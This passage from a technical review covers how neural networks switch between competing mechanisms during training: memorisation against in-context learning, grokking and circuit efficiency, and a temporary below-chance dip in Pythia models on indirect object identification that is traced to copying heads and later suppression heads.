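of its former size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ is the share of common-token queries whose answer differs from the usual partner. If these are 10 and 5 per cent, the induction circuit gets 14.5 per cent of the gradient it would otherwise get. It still forms, but later, and it handles the queries that memory gets wrong. The later mechanism here supplements the earlier one instead of displacing it.

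### Common and rare classes

A network need not change mechanism on all inputs at once. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from that of the 2022 Omniglot study) models a network as two predictors and a gate. One predictor uses memory, the other uses the labels in the context, and the gate chooses between them separately for each input.

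Memory is unreliable for a class the network has seldom seen and improves with each example. The context predictor works immediately, but irrelevant labels in the context limit its accuracy. Suppose there are ten classes and eight labelled examples in the context, one of them irrelevant. If the context predictor can focus only as sharply as Chan, Chen and colleagues allow in their illustration, its loss is at least 0.028. Memory can be modelled with a standard estimator that has seen an item $n$ times, always with the same label, and gives that label a probability of $(n+\tfrac12)/(n+5)$. The estimator's loss is 0.36 after 10 sightings, 0.044 after 100 and 0.022 after 200. It overtakes the context predictor after about 160.

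An item that is the query once in every 100 inputs reaches that point after 16,000 inputs, while one that is the query once in every 10,000 reaches it after 1.6 million. Between 16,000 and 1.6 million inputs, the network should use memory for the first item and context for the second. This split would be hidden in overall accuracy but visible in separate scores for common and rare classes on inputs with changed labels.

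The gate is set before it is clear which predictor will do better on new data. Chan, Chen and colleagues therefore analyse its regret, the extra loss it incurs compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. They show that with standard gradient methods the average regret shrinks towards zero, so the gate's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. This result applies to their simplified model, and they used experiments to check whether transformers behave similarly.

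In-context learning mostly faded sooner where classes were easier to memorise. In an artificial task with five common and five rare classes, it faded sooner for the common ones. When the items were noisier, which makes memorising harder, in-context learning did not fade. In an Omniglot version with 20 common and 1,603 rare characters, the network never showed in-context learning for the common characters, while for the rare ones it appeared and then declined. A common character came up about 200 times in the first 200 training steps, but a rare one took 100,000 steps to come up as often.

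One Omniglot result contradicts the theory. When the images were very noisy, a network trained only to memorise never did better than one trained only on inputs that included a relevant example, yet the ordinary transformer still lost in-context learning. These separate networks only approximate the two predictors, since the one meant to use context may also have memorised labels.

The team also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live. They then asked where each person lives, after stating a different, made-up city in the prompt. The original model always repeated the city from the prompt. The fine-tuned model did so for four people, gave the memorised city for two and answered something else for the other two. So memorising can override the context in a real language model, but eight questions after deliberate fine-tuning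 are little evidence about ordinary pretraining.

### When the starting weights choose the components

In the cases so far, the competing mechanisms give different answers on some inputs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies a three-layer transformer in which three induction circuits can form, all carrying out the same algorithm with different pairs of heads. The researchers varied the starting values of two weights and recorded which circuit formed. One weight controls how strongly the second head matches against information from the first, and the other controls how strongly the third head matches against information from the second.

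The circuit in layers 2 and 3 benefited when one of its own weights started large, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited when a weight it does not use started large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both weights to start large, although it uses only one of them. The researchers suggest that the other weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so helps the one in layers 1 and 2. This explanation is a tentative interpretation of the pattern of outcomes, but training records from 12 seeds appear to support it.

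Because all three circuits use the same rule, even a diagnostic evaluation that separates copying from memory cannot distinguish them. A researcher who finds one of them in a trained network cannot assume that another network has it in the same layers, even if the two networks have identical benchmark curves.

### What each explanation predicts about the curve

| Explanation | What decides the outcome | Where a curve is likely to mislead |
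|---|---|---|
| Loss against complexity (Carroll and colleagues; *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) | Accuracy gained by memorising, set against its complexity | At intermediate task diversity, when the test uses only training tasks |
| Learning speed (Nguyen and Reddy; Gibson and colleagues) | Which subcircuit reduces the error first | Near a threshold, when the curve comes from one seed or an average of several |
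| Accuracy per class (Chan, Chen and colleagues) | Which predictor is better for each input | When one score combines common and rare classes |
| Starting weights (*Invariant Learning Dynamics*) | Initial strengths of circuits that share or compete for layers | Whenever someone infers from the score which components are at work |

Under each of the first three explanations, greater diversity in the training data delays memorising. The explanations are also partly compatible, because a race can determine which mechanism forms first and a difference in loss can determine which one remains.

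Two findings on regularisation seem to conflict. Nguyen and Reddy needed a penalty on the attention head to make copying fade, whereas Carroll and colleagues' networks moved away from ridge without any weight penalty. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' regression task, memorising gives a lower training loss, which is enough to cause the switch. In Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, both methods can bring the loss close to zero, so something else has to favour memorising.

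Two other results fit this reading. In-context learning lasted when Singh and colleagues made the matching image identical to the query, which removed a disadvantage of copying. It also lasted for millions of steps when Chan, Chen and colleagues used an artificial task that both methods could solve perfectly. But in their similar test on Omniglot, in-context learning weakened, and they could not establish whether memory had any advantage there.

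If this is right, the switch should be easiest to see in the training loss when the later mechanism is clearly more accurate. As the number of training tasks grows, that advantage shrinks and the switch comes later. The latest switches would therefore be the hardest to notice in the training loss, so testing on new tasks would matter most in long training runs on varied data.

The explanations differ more sharply about the role of chance. The formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* contains no term for the starting weights, so it gives one prediction for a given dataset and training time. The racing accounts predict that two runs with the same settings can end up with different mechanisms near a threshold, and the experiments confirmed this. The formula may still describe typical behaviour well, but it cannot predict which mechanism a particular network near the threshold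 has learned.

The accounts also disagree about what happens if training on very diverse data continues indefinitely. The Bayesian formula that Carroll and colleagues use implies that memorising always takes over eventually. Gibson and colleagues expect capacity to limit this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* allows that memorising may never take over if the two predictors come to give nearly the same answers. In its urn task, however, even networks trained on many different urns drifted slowly towards memorising. A flat curve on new tasks could therefore mean that the general mechanism is permanent, or that the run ended too soon to show its decline.

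None of these accounts readily explains why a mechanism would fade and then return. In all of them, further training on the same data increasingly favors memory, so the switch should happen only once. Yet OLMo3-32B lost and regained an in-context ability within about 40 billion tokens, and in-context learning came back in one of the small Omniglot networks with MLP layers. In practice, the data vary during training, which might cause repeated switches, but these accounts assume a fixed distribution.

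The simple form of the trade-off between loss and complexity given above also doesn't explain why a network changes to a simpler solution when both solutions fit the training data equally well. Grokking is one such change. Researchers have explained it by circuit efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces with weights of a given size.

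## Grokking as a contest between memorising and generalising circuits

In grokking, a network first learns to answer all its training examples correctly but does little better than chance on held-out ones. Thousands of steps later, its test accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

In the network that researchers have examined most closely, the circuit for the general solution formed well before the jump in the benchmark curve, even though such a jump would usually be read as the moment the solution formed.

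### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low for about the first 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

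The trained network used the "clock" algorithm, which adds angles on a circle:

1. The token vectors encode $a$ as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$. The frequencies are $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. For the cosine they use the rule $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, where $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ is the angle for $b$.
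3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for the five frequencies.

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k=14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. If the cosines for all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

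A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss substantially, but removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

### Three phases behind one jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much each checkpoint relied on it with two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it is low if the trigonometric circuit can solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network can still answer these pairs from memory.

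| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, the ordinary curves showed no sign of change, but excluded loss rose, which means that the network was relying less and less on memory, even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss fell, which means that the trigonometric circuit was getting better at the task. It kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving at the jump, though it had mostly formed by then. Nanda and colleagues could calculate both measures only after training, because they took the key frequencies from the finished network.

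A simulation by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, helps explain why a growing circuit can leave test accuracy unchanged. A generalising circuit adds $g$ to the logit of the right answer on every pair. A memorising circuit adds $m$ to the right answer on training pairs, but to a wrong answer on held-out pairs. With 113 possible answers, the probabilities of the right one are

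$$p_{\text{train}} = \frac{e^{g+m}}{112+e^{g+m}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}} = \frac{e^{g}}{111+e^{g}+e^{m}}.$$

Suppose $g$ grows steadily while $g+m$ stays at 20. When $g$ is 8 and $m$ is 12, the network assigns a probability of 1.8 per cent to the right answer for a held-out pair. When $g$ is 12 and $m$ is 8, that probability is 98 per cent. The training probability stays above 99.9999 per cent throughout. Test accuracy jumps when $g$ overtakes $m$, even though both circuits change steadily.

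### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why the generalising circuit should overtake the memorising one. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the training loss, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even if the network's answers on the training data stay the same.

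Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn than the memorising one. When Varma and colleagues made the two circuits equally fast in their simulation, test loss fell together with training loss. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the generalising circuit never grew.

The same model shows how the circuits divide the work. Let $P_g$ and $P_m$ be the norms that the generalising and memorising circuits need to produce a logit of 1. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by some factor multiplies the output by that factor to the power $\kappa$, so a logit of size $w$ needs a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The total loss is

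$$L_{\text{train}}(w_g+w_m) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(w_g^{2/\kappa}P_g^2 + w_m^{2/\kappa}P_m^2\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. The training loss depends only on the sum of the two logits, so the penalty determines how they share it. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the penalty is lowest when

$$\frac{w_m}{w_g} = \left(\frac{P_g}{P_m}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

In the simulation, $\kappa$ was 1.2 and memorising needed twice the norm, so the memorising circuit should end up an eighth as strong as the generalising one. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the less efficient circuit should disappear.

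Adding training examples increases $P_m$, because a memorising circuit has to store each one, but leaves $P_g$ unchanged, because a generalising circuit already gets them right. Memorising probably needs a smaller norm when there are only a handful of examples, so the two norms should be equal at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Because $\alpha$ does not appear in the ratio, stronger weight decay should not move this point, though it may change how long the switch takes.

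To test the argument, they trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that the trigonometric algorithm produced nearly all of their output. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. This norm also varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones.

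### Losing the general solution, or reaching only part of it

The theory predicts that a network can lose a general solution it has already learned if the dataset shrinks below the critical size, because memorising then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. As predicted, test accuracy depended sharply on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. They found similar results on many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

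Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but here the researchers only removed examples. The training score therefore did not show that the network had replaced its algorithm.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory allows either one to take over completely, or the network to settle on a mixture of the two and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

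Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. In one, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 per cent as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. Anyone who stopped training during the plateau could reasonably have concluded that the network had converged.

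The critical size also depends on a network's history. One network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs. Networks that had already learned the general solution kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

Test accuracy can also drop sharply long after grokking, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports for two models, an MLP and a network trained on modular addition. In the MLP, weight decay reduced the drop, which fits the idea that weight decay limits memorisation.

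### Why memory loses here and wins elsewhere

In the Omniglot networks, a strategy that relies on memory replaced in-context learning, which works for any character, whereas in grokking the general solution replaces memorisation. Ungrokking shows that memorisation can also replace the general solution within the same network and task. Training favours whichever solution has the lower total of training loss and weight penalty, which is not always the more general one.

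For modular addition, both solutions can bring the training loss close to zero, so the penalty decides which one wins, and the number of examples determines how large the penalty for memorising is. In the small Omniglot network, by contrast, copying probably lost because its training loss was slightly higher, since it lasted when identical drawings removed that disadvantage. Copying faded more slowly when there were more characters, just as ungrokking requires a small dataset, because in both cases memorising is harder when there is more to memorise.

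Which solution forms first depends mainly on speed, except near a threshold like the one Nguyen and Reddy found. If the faster solution also has the lower total, it forms first and the network does not switch to the other.

Varma and colleagues proposed that efficiency also explains why L2 regularisation preserved in-context learning in the Omniglot networks. Copying labels from the context works for every character, so with enough characters it should need a smaller weight norm than memorising each character's label. This fits the result for moderate penalties, but does not explain why in-context learning faded again under stronger ones, where memorisation never developed.

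### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, and when the networks had plenty of data, training and test loss fell together. One could therefore argue that grokking is specific to small datasets and weight decay, with little relevance to other networks. Varma and colleagues called the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because others had observed grokking without it.

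Rounding error explains many of the failures to grok without regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network fits its training data, most of each update scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. When the right logit is roughly 17 above all the others, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the other terms in the softmax sum, so the computed loss is exactly zero. The right answer then no longer contributes to the gradient, and learning can stop before the network generalises.

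Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked on three standard datasets without weight decay, even though their weight norms rose substantially. In another experiment, removing the part of each update that only rescales the logits let networks generalise without the usual delay. So weight decay is not necessary for grokking, but it may help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue.

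*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay and with growing weight norms, and disputes Nanda and colleagues' view that the jump comes when weight decay removes what the network has memorised. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the jump depends on the relative strength of the circuits. In the simulation above, $g$ can overtake $m$ because $m$ shrinks or because $g$ grows faster. This cleanup may have caused the jump in Nanda and colleagues' network without being required in every network. An explanation based on a weight penalty is incomplete unless something else also favours efficient circuits, and Varma and colleagues suspected that gradient descent itself does.

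### How much of the delay comes from small datasets?

The argument about small datasets has more support. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the delay as a race. They trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise. They also measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equivalent set of random labels. Memorising took about

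$$12.07\,e^{11.11 f}$$

epochs, where $f$ is the share of the network's storage capacity that the labels fill. That is 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half.

Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later. The smallest size at which every seed showed a delay correlated imperfectly with the size at which the memorisation and generalisation times crossed.

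Larger primes give more training examples, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye extrapolated that above a prime of about 168, no network size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. The long delay therefore seems to depend on a dataset small enough to memorise quickly. A network that generalises immediately may still be able to memorise, but its test curve would not show the competition between the two circuits.

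Claims about when grokking occurs also need many training runs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), single runs of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters suggested that grokking hit a hard capability limit, depended on the number of processor threads and failed on GPUs. Repeating the runs with more seeds refuted all three claims. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) similarly attributes most of the apparent difference between transformers and MLPs to their optimiser and regularisation settings.

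### Similar delays in language model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it by repetition. But in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each input through only a few of them.

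Using ten checkpoints, Li and colleagues grouped training texts by when the loss on them became low and stable. They then matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This delay was longer for texts the model took longer to fit, and its timing varied between groups.

The routes through the experts also kept changing after the loss had levelled off. Similar texts came to use more similar routes, except in the last layer. Two measures of routing correlated with benchmark accuracy in all four subject areas, with coefficients of at least 0.92 in absolute value. But these correlations come from only a few checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate.

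Li and colleagues also define grokking more loosely than usual. They treat a low, stable loss as memorisation, although a model can also predict a text well by learning general patterns. They had no held-out set matched to the training data, and they fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* criticises the fine-tuning in particular, because the delay might not come from pretraining alone.

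That study instead split grammar questions by whether their key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical rules, models with 60 million parameters reached 80 per cent accuracy on the questions with seen phrases between 100 and 900 steps earlier than on those with unseen phrases. Random splits of the same questions rarely produced lags this long. A sixth rule showed no lag.

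This is better evidence that generalisation can lag behind exposure, but the delay is much milder than in modular addition. The models had not fitted the seen phrases perfectly, and they had probably met the same grammar in other sentences. Unseen phrases may also contain rarer words, which would make them harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Only these six of the 67 rules passed the selection criteria, so the results don't indicate how common such delays are. Neither study isolated memorising and generalising circuits, so it remains unclear whether competition between circuits causes the delays in language models.

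## A score that falls below chance when one mechanism matures before another

*Copying Before Suppression*, by Dahiya and Blondin, gives clearer evidence of competing mechanisms in language models. It uses a task on which small models fall below chance early in training and then recover. Dahiya and Blondin traced the fall to attention heads that copy the wrong name, and much of the recovery to heads that later learn to suppress it.

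### The wrong name wins for a while

Most readers would finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model has to choose the name that appears once over the name that appears twice. The prompts vary which name comes first, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the earlier one. Dahiya and Blondin compared only the logits of the two names, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

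The tests covered checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each, accuracy began near 50 per cent, dropped to around 30 per cent or a little higher within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and later rose to almost 100 per cent. The 160-million model reached its lowest accuracy, 31.7 per cent, at step 2,000. Its loss on a sample of ordinary text fell throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the training loss would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

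At this point the model gave the repeated name, "John", a probability of 2.4 per cent and the right name 1.2 per cent. On almost 99 per cent of prompts, its most likely next token was neither name. A benchmark that required the model to produce the right name would have given a score close to zero and probably would not have shown the dip. The dip was also brief, so testing only every 10,000 steps would have missed it under any scoring rule.

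Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent, with a mean of 27.7. In the original run, the dip also appeared with new names and sentences, and with two-token names. They also chose the worst checkpoint using one set of names and measured it with another, which guards against mistaking an unlucky score for a real minimum.

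### Heads that copy the wrong name

The below-chance score, like the one in history C, suggested that part of the model was favoring the wrong name. To find that part, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head at a time and selected the heads whose replacement made the model favor the right name more. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of the 144 heads. They fixed this set before testing its effect on new names and sentences.

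The researchers replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats. They used an average because an output from a single other prompt might carry a third name, which could improve the result simply by competing with "John". The replacement raised the margin of the right name over the repeated one by 0.80. The researchers also built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. In a separate test on identical prompts, replacing the selected heads raised the margin by 1.09, while replacing any comparison set raised it by less than 0.06.

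This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt the same and replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had a different name there. The logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads pass on whichever name they read.

At all three model sizes, two mentions of a name raised its logit by less than the sum of what each mention adds alone. If the model detected the repetition and gave the repeated name a bonus, the increase should have been larger than that sum. The result fits better with the simpler explanation that a name that appears twice gives the copying heads two places to copy from.

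### Suppression develops later

Dahiya and Blondin searched the fully trained models for the head whose removal did the most damage to the right answer. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head directs 93 per cent of its attention from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". At the low point of the dip, it gave that position less than 1 per cent of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy began to recover, its attention to that position had risen to 85 per cent.

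To test whether this head matters, the researchers copied its weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point and left every other weight unchanged. They then ran the early network normally, with one fully trained head.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Margin at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Change in margin from replacing the copying heads | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
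| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention, low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention, end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Margin at the low point with the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Accuracy at the low point with the head's final weights | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the gap to the final margin closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

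Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7 per cent of the gap, so mature weights do not help in general. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160-million-parameter model raised accuracy only to 36 per cent, so the head was not already doing its later job too weakly.

The recovery depends on more than one head. In the 410-million model, adding the final weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68 to 88 per cent. In the fully trained 160-million model, accuracy stayed at 78 per cent when the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output with an average.

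The transplant shows what the mature head can do in an early network, but it doesn't show that the head's growth started the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160-million-parameter model and saved checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Its copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800 and accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, but a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. These dates are approximate, but they suggest that some other change may have started the recovery.

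### Why one intervention helps early and harms late

The clearest sign that the computation changed is that the same intervention had opposite effects at two checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual-stream vectors at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5 of the 160-million-parameter model, with vectors from a prompt that has a different name there. This raised the margin from −0.75 to +0.20 at the low point, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the effects come from removing the original information, not from adding another name.

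Both interventions leave the margin fairly close to zero, probably because without the second "John", each name in effect appears once and the model has little reason to prefer either. The intervention therefore measures how much the second mention contributes to the margin, which is about −0.95 at the low point and +4.12 at the end. Early in training, the second mention mostly gives the model more of "John" to copy, which lowers the margin. Later, the suppressing head relies on it to identify which name to suppress.

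This reading fits the results at other positions. Disrupting the first "John" helped the right answer at both checkpoints, and disrupting "Mary" hurt it at both. Only the effect of disrupting the second "John" changed sign. However, the intervention replaces everything the network stores at that position, so it can't show which piece of information the later heads need.

The early network probably registered the repetition even though it often chose the wrong name. *Detection Without Suppression*, which describes the same dip, reports that a linear probe could detect whether the name at the second position was a repeat with 99 per cent accuracy, when the model chose the right name only 41 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the model uses, since a probe on an untrained network already reached about 89 per cent. Dahiya and Blondin tested the signal's role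 directly by subtracting the direction that best separated repeated from new names. Accuracy should have improved if that signal had caused the errors, but it fell from 31.7 to as low as 23 per cent.

The role of the copying heads also changed during training. Replacing them helped much less at later checkpoints and did not always help. In another test on the 160-million model, the same set of heads eventually became useful. An ablation at one checkpoint can therefore mislead about both the size and the sign of the same component's effect at another.

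### How general is the pattern, and why does copying come first?

The full account, with copying heads and a suppressing head, covers only the three Pythia models in the table. Dahiya and Blondin ran fewer tests on other models. Disrupting the second mention helped early in training and hurt late in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-1B, although the early benefit in OLMo was only 0.04. Two separately trained GPT-2 models also developed suppression late, but in different heads. The order in which the mechanisms develop seems to recur more reliably than the specific heads involved.

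Other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model reads the capitals of two countries and must then repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 57 per cent at step 512 to 8 per cent at step 3,000, then rose to 92 per cent by the end of training. A head that later suppressed the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip. In a test of subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the effect of disrupting a misleading noun was small but stayed positive throughout training.

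Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or copying may be correct more often in the training text. To test the influence of the data, they trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten networks fell below chance on the rarer rule at some point, so training mostly on copying examples is enough to produce a dip.

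They also mixed naming sentences into ordinary text for a larger network. When these made up 5 or 15 per cent of the sequences, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered with all three random seeds. At 30 per cent, accuracy was already above chance at the first test after training began. This suggests that the data influence the dip, but Pythia's training text contains no such controlled mixture. The researchers also trained two small models only on web text. Both came to prefer the repeated name slightly, and neither developed a strong preference for the right one. The experiments reproduce parts of Pythia's history but don't explain why ordinary pretraining produces all of it.

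### Competition that outlasts training

Suppression does not always prevail by the end of training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied fully trained models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. The recalled answer scored higher than the copied one in only 4 per cent of cases in GPT-2 small and 30 per cent in Pythia-6.9B.

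Two attention heads in GPT-2 small worked against copying, but a reader might miss them because the model would score 96 per cent on a test that counted "Google" as correct. These heads supplied about 70 per cent of the total contribution from heads that favoured the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the copied word by five, the model favoured the factual answer over the copied one in 50 per cent of cases, up from 4.13 per cent. Ablating both heads instead reduced the rate to 0.65 per cent.

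*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the main result but identifies a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that each model could complete correctly on its own, but GPT-2 small gave the fact as its top answer for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. With properly filtered prompts, the same change to the two heads still raised the fact's share from 5 to 46 per cent.

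The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the fact in 50 per cent of cases without any intervention. The original prompt repeats its opening, which makes it easy to copy the false answer. On a benchmark, the same network given the same false claim could therefore fail to give the fact nearly always or only half the time, depending on the wording.

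Strengthening the two heads on these questions raised the share of factual answers to 94 per cent among those that named either company, but more answers named neither. This would be expected if the heads suppress copying without supplying the fact. The intervention worked best for cars and computers, where product names often contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential heads raised the factual share only from 15 to 22 per cent. The function may be spread over more heads in that model, or the method may have missed the important ones.

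The role of an individual head can also depend on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that one component can contribute to both stored knowledge and information from the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads can switch between supporting stored knowledge and supporting the context when the conflict changes slightly. It is therefore safer to describe two competing computations than two fixed groups of heads.

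The balance between recalling memorized text and following the prompt may also shift during training. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) is an early report of scores that fall during pretraining while general performance stays high. Michaelov and Bergen tested Pythia models on 12 tasks known to be harder for larger models, and found declines on up to eight of them in the 12-billion-parameter model. One task asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy" instead of "fonder". Stronger recall of the original would explain the decline, but they measured only the models' answers. In the later OLMo3 results, models repeatedly switched between following the prompt and following memory, which suggests that such a decline need not be permanent.

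### When opposite trends cancel in an average

The Pythia dip is visible because the correct answer to every question in the test is the name mentioned only once. Suppose the test also contained an equal number of questions on which copying the repeated name was correct. If the model got 32 per cent of the original questions right and 68 per cent of the new ones, its average would be 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

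Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report a cancellation of this kind on real benchmarks. Their curves compare 56 finished models by the amount of computation used to train them, which depends on model size and the quantity of training text. They did not follow any model through training or look for circuits. They sorted the questions in each benchmark by difficulty and scored each answer by

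$$-(p-1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right option as a share of the probability given to all the options. The score is 0 for complete confidence in the right answer and −1 for none.

On six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, scores on easy questions tended to rise, fall and rise again as computation increased, while scores on hard questions tended to fall and then rise. At first the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average score stayed flat. The average began to climb steeply at about the point where scores on easy questions started rising again.

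The cancellation is easier to see in individual questions. For a question about what comes from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. For a question about what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, they assigned the right answer, "none of these", probabilities of 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18. From the smallest model to the next, the probability of the right answer rose sharply on the first question but fell on the second.

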